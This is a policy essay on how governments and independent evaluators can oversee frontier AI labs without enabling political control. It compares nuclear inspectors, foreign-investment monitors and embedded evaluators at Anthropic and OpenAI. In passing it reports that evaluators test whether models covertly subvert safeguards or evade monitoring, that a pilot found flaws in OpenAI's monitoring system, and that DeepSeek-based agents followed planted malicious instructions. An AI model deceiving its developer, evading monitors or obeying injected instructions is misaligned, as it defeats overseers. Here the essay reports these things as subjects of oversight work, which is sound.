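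The bill is better than Anthropic's framework in one respect. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The same rule could apply to a list of dangers, so that Congress could add new risks but the overseer could not expand its own remit. Because Congress might act too slowly for this field, the law could also allow emergency additions that expire after a few months.

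Legisletter's *S. 2938*, in a copy from June 2026, shows no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. House members have since worked on other texts. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft that would require large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk and obtain a form of third-party audit. U.S. Congress' *The Frontier Act* (2026), in a text dated 22 July, has a list of critical safety incidents close to Anthropic's: compromised weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer. Nothing on that list concerns opinions. The House text's loss-of-control category is wider than Anthropic's, which includes only incidents that cause death or injury.

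### Why formal procedures are harder to abuse

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended formal powers in May 2026, although he sees significant drawbacks in prior restraint, which requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. He thinks such a system would be good, and eventually necessary, if it covered only the biggest models from the leading labs and used formal procedures that were "difficult to abuse". He argues that informal control "enables massive corruption".

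When officials decide case by case, a lab that is treated worse than its rival cannot point to a rule the officials broke. Written criteria do not make officials honest, but they help produce evidence of dishonesty, because the lab can compare the two decisions and ask for an explanation. A lab that knows the test in advance can also prepare for it, and depends less on connections in the White House.

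Mowshowitz does not expect Washington to do this well. He also accepts that even a good system would slow the spread of useful models, favour companies with early access and give foreign customers a reason to avoid American AI. He would prefer to have the Commerce Department's testing unit, then called CAISI, do the work. Its tests carried no consequences at the time and had not noticeably slowed releases. He quotes a commenter from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes pre-approval, who thought this kind of executive authority would be "ripe for abuse no matter the administration".

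That objection would be decisive if the government would otherwise leave AI labs alone, but that is hard to believe after the export-control directive against Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI notes that senior officials were even considering mandatory licensing, like that used for drugs, around the time of the voluntary order of 2 June.

### Resident inspectors in nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest American example of stationing government officials inside the facilities they oversee, which Amodei's plan does not do for AI labs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has kept resident inspectors at plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and the NRC put the total at about 150 in December 2022. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns.

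The access rule, which FindLaw reproduces, gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they show identification and meet the site's security and radiation requirements. The plant must give them a rent-free private office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Their authority is much smaller than their access. An inspector who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and NRC management, which considers enforcement. *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, an NRC manual chapter from March 2025, makes line managers responsible for overseeing judgments about how serious a finding is and whether to enforce. They also check that inspectors support their findings with facts and avoid "personal interpretations and opinions". A plant can complain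 about an inspector to the regional administrator, and about the administrator to a more senior official. Inspectors spend at least a week each year at another site and may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which makes it harder for them to grow too friendly with its managers.

The agency's remit is also close to a fixed list. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) organises inspections around seven "cornerstones", among them emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers and security. Managers must stop inspectors from tracking or charting minor issues. A similar rule could bar monitors at AI labs from keeping their own records of a model's political answers, which they could otherwise easily collect during security work.

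The eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out how the Commission issues formal orders. An order must state the alleged violations or hazardous facts and the proposed action. The plant has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. The Commission can make an order take effect at once if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, but it must give reasons. The plant can then argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". It must produce evidence for that claim, but the NRC's staff carry the burden of persuading the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order.

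This is far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it received a Friday evening directive with no specific details. The protection is incomplete because a presiding officer who rejects an immediate order can only refer the matter to the Commission, and the order remains in force until the Commission acts. An early hearing before a judge outside the agency would better protect an AI lab that is losing sales every week.

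The NRC also depends on its independence from the White House. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the Trump administration is eroding that independence. The group objects to a decision to phase out agency-led exercises that simulate terrorist attacks on plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes wider changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38% but keep two resident inspectors at each plant. The agency cites the industry's improved record, a bipartisan law and a presidential order. The cuts may be justified, since the safety record is good, but they show that a president can influence how thoroughly inspectors examine plants without giving any of them an improper order.

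An AI monitor would also have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, because reactor inspectors have decades of operating data, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure loss of control. A monitor who reads an AI lab's logs could also learn about people's politics, which a reactor's logs don't reveal.

### Monitors under foreign-investment agreements

A second American model attaches the monitor to an agreement with one company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews certain foreign investments for national security risks. If it finds a risk that other laws cannot adequately address, it can negotiate or impose conditions on the deal.

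The company may have to appoint a security officer to run compliance day to day, and a security director or observer for its board. CFIUS expects these people to meet officials without other company representatives present and to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest. Where the foreign investor must stay passive, a proxy holder or voting trustee can represent it in the company's governance. Outside monitors and auditors can check compliance and report to the government agencies responsible for the agreement. Those agencies decide how to respond to a breach.

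GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) that the number of these agreements had risen roughly fourfold in a decade, and that the committee's members had no shared, documented process for deciding when to enforce them. Officials said this had made it hard to respond to some violations. Monitors can therefore send reports to agencies that have not agreed on how to act. Unclear enforcement also leaves a lab with some of the uncertainty that a written agreement should remove.

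The Defense Department uses similar tools for contractors that hold security clearances and have foreign owners. Such a company may agree in writing to seat government-approved American directors, and in the strictest arrangements those directors vote the foreign owner's shares.

Individually negotiated terms can also extend beyond narrow security concerns, as TikTok's security agreement did when it touched on content. A company that needs approval for a deal has little leverage to refuse a clause, and other companies cannot easily tell whether they would get the same terms.

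Each of these tools requires some fact about the company that gives the government jurisdiction. The NRC can suspend a reactor's licence. CFIUS needs a covered transaction with a foreign person, and the Defense Department needs a contractor that wants to keep its clearance. CFIUS may have no basis to act on an American lab with no foreign owner. A foreign fund's minority stake could change that, but according to GAO, the rules for non-controlling investments generally cover only stakes that are not passive. A lab also does not need a federal licence to release a model, and the executive order of 2 June expressly does not create such a requirement.

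Congress would probably have to create a legal basis for placing a monitor in such a lab without its consent. Anthropic's framework would base it on the scale of training combined with the company's revenue or research spending, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would base it on releasing a model into interstate commerce. Either would apply to every large lab on the same terms, avoiding the separate agreements that CFIUS makes with each company.

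### Separating the monitor from the order

Nuclear regulation and foreign-investment review both suggest that whoever can see inside a company should not also give it orders. A monitor with full access to an AI lab learns which training choices produced a model's political answers. If the monitor can also delay the model's release, the lab has a reason to please them. Without that power, the lab can much more easily ignore the monitor's remarks about the model's tone.

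The agency that gives orders should have to base them on a written finding about a listed danger. If it can act only on that finding, the monitor's impression that the model is hostile to the President cannot lawfully support an order. Separating the monitor from the agency also catches honest mistakes, because someone who did not make the finding has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

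A time limit on emergency orders reduces a lab's incentive to bargain with the agency. If each week of delay costs the lab *c*, and an order lapses after *d* weeks unless a court upholds it, the delay without court review can cost at most *c* × *d*. A political concession to the agency is then worth at most that much to the lab, provided the agency cannot reissue the same order when it expires.

The rule has drawbacks. Handing a finding from one office to another takes time, and the people who decide will understand the model less well than the monitor does. It also works poorly if both offices answer to the same political appointee, who can hear the monitor's impressions in private and then find a permitted ground for an order. Separate appointments and a ban on private contact about open cases would help, but a determined White House could still get around both.

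### One finding, from monitor to court

Suppose a monitor reads a lab's test results and finds that users can trick a new model into explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The safeguards would apply in this order:

1. The monitor opens the files and questions staff. The enumerated remit applies here, and the lab keeps a log of each request. If he asks how the model was trained to discuss abortion, the log will show it.
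2. He writes up the finding, names the listed danger and attaches the test. A supervisor rejects anything outside the remit, and the lab receives a copy and can reply.
3. An outside evaluator repeats the test. The agency cannot proceed on the monitor's word alone, which is the point of Anthropic's cabined discretion.
4. A separate enforcement office decides whether the risk meets the statutory standard. It compares the result with its treatment of equally capable models from other labs.
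5. The agency issues an order with written reasons and a deadline. The order should specify the result, such as a maximum success rate for the trick, and leave the lab to choose the change in training. Otherwise officials could use a real biological danger to prescribe how the model handles other subjects.
6. The lab can go to court, where the agency has to prove its case. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a hearing, the order takes effect at once but expires unless the court upholds it.
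7. The evaluator runs the same test on the corrected model. If it passes, the order ends automatically, so nobody can hold the release while asking for something else.

A lab could still skip most of these steps by agreeing to a settlement. Under the NRC's procedure, a company that consents to an order gives up its right to a hearing and to judicial review of the order's terms. This is sensible when the order concerns a leaking valve, but a lab that wants to release a model next week might consent to a vague promise to improve the model's "reliability", and a judge would never see it. A statute could require any settlement to identify the original finding and the test that it resolves, and let the court strike out terms that go further.

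## The case for independent auditors with access and no power to command

A government monitor's passing remark carries weight because the government can also deny a lab contracts and licences or delay its releases. A private evaluator has none of those powers. If she dislikes how a model answers questions about abortion, the lab can ignore her and lose nothing. She cannot hold back a release, so the lab doesn't need to offer her a political concession to release a model sooner.

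An auditor with no power to command can still publish her findings. Publicity gives her some influence over a lab, but more over its security than over its models' politics. Outsiders cannot see whether a lab guards its weights well or whether its agents evade monitoring, so they have reason to listen to someone who has checked. But anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about immigration and judge the answer. The auditor would add something only by revealing that the lab chose a slant deliberately, and her agreement with the lab could put that subject outside her job.

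An independent evaluator loses most of this advantage if a model's release depends on her report. If the law lets an agency block a model after a bad review, an evaluator who asks for another month can hurt the lab as much as an official who does. Supporters of private evaluators therefore have to decide what should happen after a bad finding.

### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei's June plan relied on a government agency that could block releases. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, began with a step companies could take without a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised the September plan in three steps: companies would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its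 export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it would be permanent.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and tests) that run to hundreds of pages. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator, rather than the company, would choose what to examine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would also report incidents, and they would assess training as well as finished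 models, because someone who examines only the finished model may never learn what its training rewarded.

Amodei also argued that laws take time, and that voluntary standards would work better if embedded evaluators could verify them. A lab that slows down for safety falls behind if its rivals only pretend to slow down, and no lab will let a competitor inspect its training runs. An evaluator trusted by all the labs could confirm that each was keeping its word, without passing trade secrets to the others.

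Sam Altman called the evaluator commitment "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

This approach can also appeal to people who are wary of regulators. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the drawbacks. They want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, and they begin their recommendations with transparency. They would give both the government and the public more visibility, so officials would still have a role. But officials have less power to misuse if they can only observe and can't forbid anything.

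### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they act outside their instructions. For years it worked with the labs on weaker terms. In an early note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group described informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

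Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. It says they feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

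Anthropic announced the terms of outside evaluator METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended.

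Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden material. Readers then know that Anthropic removed something and whether METR thinks it had good reason. This makes it harder for Anthropic to pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret, though it might still succeed because METR cannot show readers the evidence.

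Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far its only member.

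Anthropic says it needs approval rights over new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models operate. That is reasonable for a first project. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators get better access, so those who want it have a reason to soften their criticism.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," whereas large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, but wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. The comparison also fails because a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the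 bank orders, so copying the bank model exactly would bring back a government monitor.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their assignments:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
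- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring of its models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings too.

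Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests the firm has some independence.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can limit access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property.

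OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has access to the logs, it can check them for a gap and report any it finds. If it doesn't, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports. It would also make it hard for an assessor to publish an employee's remark about the model's politics. But OpenAI can keep a true and important fact unpublished if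 only its staff can prove it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

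These agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. The terms are still better than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI over the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes that pilot.

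| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, announced October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Anthropic pledged permanent access for evaluators | Four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents, under escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
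| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Publication | Broad summary; the 61-page report stays private | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not independently disclose them | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them in public | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

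METR proposed its own terms for such work on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would fix the worst feature of Apollo's terms. Timely publication matters as much as the right to dispute a redaction, because a company could otherwise argue over wording until its model had been on sale for months, when losing the dispute would do it little harm.

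### What the White House Accord asks of an auditor

OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord of 29 September rather than to Altman's pledge, which is harder to keep. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, empower an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

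Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

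This weakness offers some protection against political control. The president convened the companies, but he does not choose their auditors, and the auditors report to each company's directors. An official who wants to know how a lab trains its model to discuss the president would have to ask the lab. He could ask informally, and a company that wants to please him could hand over the auditors' report, but the Accord gives him no right to it.

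The Accord is less careful about subject matter. The companies promise to monitor alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and "like" leaves the list open. Alignment usually means that a model behaves as its developer intends, which can include how it handles politics. The loose wording matters little while companies choose their own auditors and face no legal penalty. But the Accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law, and a law that copied its wording would give auditors and their supervisors a vague remit.

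### Who licenses the auditors

A law could give auditors the access that labs now grant voluntarily, and stop a lab from dropping an evaluator who embarrassed it. But someone would then have to decide who qualifies as an auditor.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. An elected politician would therefore have had influence over both the auditors' livelihood and the labs' legal risk. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register that any qualified auditor can join gives officials much less leverage over auditors and labs.

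Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups with the transparency laws of California and New York. Amodei now wants a federal law as well. On 30 November he proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators from either the government or "private organizations licensed by governments". He again gave bank supervision as a model.

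Licensing evaluators could bring back political control in a less visible form. An administration that disliked a lab's model could question the qualifications of the lab's evaluator instead of sending the lab an order. An evaluator who lost her licence would lose access to every company at once, and other evaluators would notice what had pleased the licensing office. If the case reached a court, it would look like a dispute about professional standards.

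The law could limit this risk by allowing the office to check only whether an evaluator has passed a published competence test, can protect secrets and has no financial interest in the lab. Anyone who met those conditions would get a fixed-term licence, which the office could revoke early only for a stated cause that it proved in court. Assigning evaluators at random, which Anthropic's framework also suggests, would prevent both the government and the lab from choosing the evaluator. Officials could still write a competence test that favoured their friends, but they would have to publish it.

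Congress could also order auditors to test models for political bias. The federal purchasing order already lets vendors show neutrality by disclosing evaluations, and an agency might come to prefer a score from a licensed evaluator. Universities and newspapers can measure a public model's slant without access to the lab. An embedded evaluator given the same job could also search training records for evidence of intent, which an official could then use in a deception case. A statute could prevent this by limiting embedded evaluators to named dangers and leaving questions of slant to people without privileged access.

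Evaluators' notes create a similar problem, because a government that could subpoena them might learn about a model's political training without questioning the lab. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Labs presumably insist on such rules to protect trade secrets, but the rules also leave fewer copies for officials to demand. A law could go further and bar agencies from using an evaluator's notes for anything outside her remit.

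Risk reports required by law may also be worse than voluntary ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He thinks companies could game any risk report that a statute specifies, and that good reports depend on people who respect the spirit of the exercise.

### The charge that evaluators belong to one camp

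Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, argues that the auditors are legally separate from Anthropic "but not functionally so". It cites shared funding, personal ties and common roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that began working on the dangers of AI early. On this view, a law requiring embedded evaluators would place Anthropic's associates inside its competitors and give Anthropic influence over the whole industry.

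The concern is partly fair, because few people can evaluate a frontier model, many of them know one another, and the labs choose their evaluators. But Hot Air goes too far in claiming that Anthropic has effectively built or funded the only organisations that can do the work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Commerce Department's CAISI both test frontier models, and Anthropic's other partners include Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

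Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's conditions require evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk displeasing a lab. However, it has accepted free computing credits from AI companies. A critic could also reasonably ask who its donors are and what else they fund.

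METR's published work is better evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR called the report inadequate to establish one of its points. It also expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent to a staff survey had never directly answered a question about whether the model could soon fill a junior job. A friendly reviewer could easily have let that pass. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood pilot found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system within three weeks.

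These examples don't address a subtler version of the charge. People who believe that AI could kill everyone will choose tests and interpret ambiguous results with that fear in mind, and no rule about shareholdings would detect this bias. Publishing the methods would help, because sceptics could then repeat the tests. Labs could also admit some evaluators who think the danger is exaggerated. If they looked at the same logs and agreed that a safeguard had failed, the finding would be much harder to dismiss.

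Even if the charge is true, it concerns how dangerous evaluators think AI is and which companies benefit, not what a chatbot says about elections. No evaluator is publicly known to have pressed a lab to change a political answer. But an administration that believed the charge, or found it useful, would have an excuse to replace today's evaluators with its own supporters, which is another reason to give the licensing office little discretion.

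### When a lab ignores a finding

An evaluator without power can find a serious danger and watch the lab release the model anyway. Government testers already face a version of this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing confirmed this. That may well be true, but the public has only OpenAI's word for it. After the summer pilot, OpenAI similarly told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes.

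A right to retest would let an evaluator repeat her test on the corrected system and publish the result, without giving her any command over the lab, which could still release the model whenever it liked. If the lab refused the retest, she could report the refusal. Customers and insurers would then have better evidence than the company's assurance, though a lab confident of its sales might not care.

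Amodei does not think publicity is enough. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his proposed law would again let the government block dangerous models. Others think even that is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

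Private evaluators seem to offer the best protection against political control as long as their reports can cause a lab nothing worse than embarrassment, but they offer the least protection against a lab willing to accept that. If Congress ties a government decision to their findings, it can keep some of the protection against political control by setting a deadline for each review. An evaluator who missed the deadline would publish what she had, and her lateness alone could not hold up the release. She would then have little ability to extract concessions by threatening delay. A lab could try to use up the time by withholding records, so delays caused by its obstruction should not count toward the deadline.

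## Whether security can be separated from what a model says

A government monitor and a licensed auditor would both work under a list of what they may do, which restrains them only if other people can tell when they have gone beyond it. If a monitor hired to prevent theft asks how a model discusses abortion, anyone can see that he has exceeded his role. But if he asks for everything the lab has taught its model about the Chinese government, saying he is looking for foreign tampering, no one can tell from the request whether he is doing his job or gathering evidence that the model is softer on China than the administration would like.

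The table sorts the usual subjects of oversight by how closely each involves the model's political answers. "Hidden loyalty" in the table means that someone has secretly trained a model to serve a particular person, company or state.

| Subject | Group | Contact with the model's political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security | None |
| Isolation of networks | Security | None |
| Insider threats | Security | Slight, through staff vetting and searches of training data |
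| Refusals on weapons | Mixed | A broad refusal can also cover public debate about science and war |
| Deception | Mixed | The auditor has to know what the lab told the model to say |
| Persuasion | Mixed | Fraud and ordinary political argument use the same skill |
| Hidden loyalties | Mixed | The auditor looks for favouritism towards a person or a state |
| Foreign propaganda | Mixed | Someone has to list the claims that count as propaganda |
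| Elections, history, social policy | Content | Complete |

### Where the line is clear

Protecting a model's weights requires almost no attention to what the model says. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the final text, includes a security appendix under which signatories keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, restrict who can enter the data centres, and limit how many people can reach the weights directly. An inspector can check all of this without questioning the model, and the weights would be worth stealing regardless of what the model said about a topic such as tariffs.

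Protection against insider threats is slightly harder to separate from what a model says. Under the code, labs are expected to run background checks on staff who might have access to unreleased weights, and to check training data for signs of tampering. An official who supervises the background checks could take an interest in an engineer's political donations, and one who supervises the tampering checks has a reason to read the data. A statute could leave both jobs to the lab and let the official verify only that the lab did them.

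Ordering a lab to change how its model describes slavery or the minimum wage does not make the model's weights harder to steal or its agents easier to stop. The model's answers on these subjects can be wrong and can do harm, but security officials have no special knowledge of these subjects.

### Why the mixed subjects resist drafting

The EU code defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". An auditor who applies that definition needs to know which beliefs are false. She can check a model's claim that it deleted a file by looking for the file, but to judge a claim that a tax cut raised wages, she has to take a side in an argument among economists.

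An auditor can avoid ruling on the truth by comparing what the model does with what its developer told it to do, but she then needs the developer's written principles. A model that declines to say which party is better may be following an instruction to stay neutral, or it may have learned to favour one party in its other answers while denying it. To tell which, the auditor has to read the instructions and probably some of the training examples. Those documents also record how the lab decided to handle abortion, immigration and the president.

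The European drafters accepted this. Under the code, evaluation teams should receive the model's specifications, its system prompt and relevant training data, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. With that qualifier, an evaluator testing for malware would not see the lab's guidance on abortion. The qualifier restricts access much less when she is testing whether the model follows its principles in general, because any part of the guidance could be relevant.

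Hidden loyalties make the same problem worse. To find one, an auditor would ask the model about many people and institutions, look for any that it treats unusually well, and search the training data for the cause. An official who suspected a bias against the president would run the same search, starting with the president. A drafter can't easily forbid the official's search without hampering the auditor's.

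A model's most dangerous hidden loyalty would probably be to someone who already holds power, and a monitor whom that person appointed has the least reason to look for it. This seems a good argument for having outside evaluators check for hidden loyalties. For other subjects that involve both security and what a model says, the overseer's remit may have to limit what she can report and order, because it can't do much to limit what she reads.

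### Britain's exclusion

Britain has tried to separate security from what models say by stating which topics fall outside its AI institute's focus. On 14 February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute will study instead.

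Peter Kyle, who made the announcement as technology secretary, also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the institute was already observing the exclusion, and announcing it mainly informed the public.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias and free speech through other programmes. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. This arrangement is sensible because it lets the government keep working on these issues while keeping them away from the office that tests the most capable models.

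The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics of the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. They have a point, since a system that wrongly denies people benefits can harm them without any attack. But another regulator can address that harm even if the security institute doesn't.

The British wording is a weak legal limit. A promise not to "focus" on free speech is not a ban on dealing with it, and a minister who made the promise in a press release could withdraw it the same way. In the same release, Kyle promises to protect citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which an ambitious official could interpret to include a good deal of political speech.

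The institute has since studied political speech. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), five of whose eight authors work there, measured how well models argue for positions on British policy but did not grade the positions. An institute can measure what a model is able to do without judging what it ought to say, and that distinction is more useful to a drafter than the word "focus".

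### CAISI's test of Chinese narratives

The US Commerce Department's testing unit, then called CAISI, crossed that line in September 2025, with some justification. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports several findings unrelated to politics. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

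The same evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says that CAISI used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for American models. At least for that model, the percentages are fairly small even though the ratio is large.

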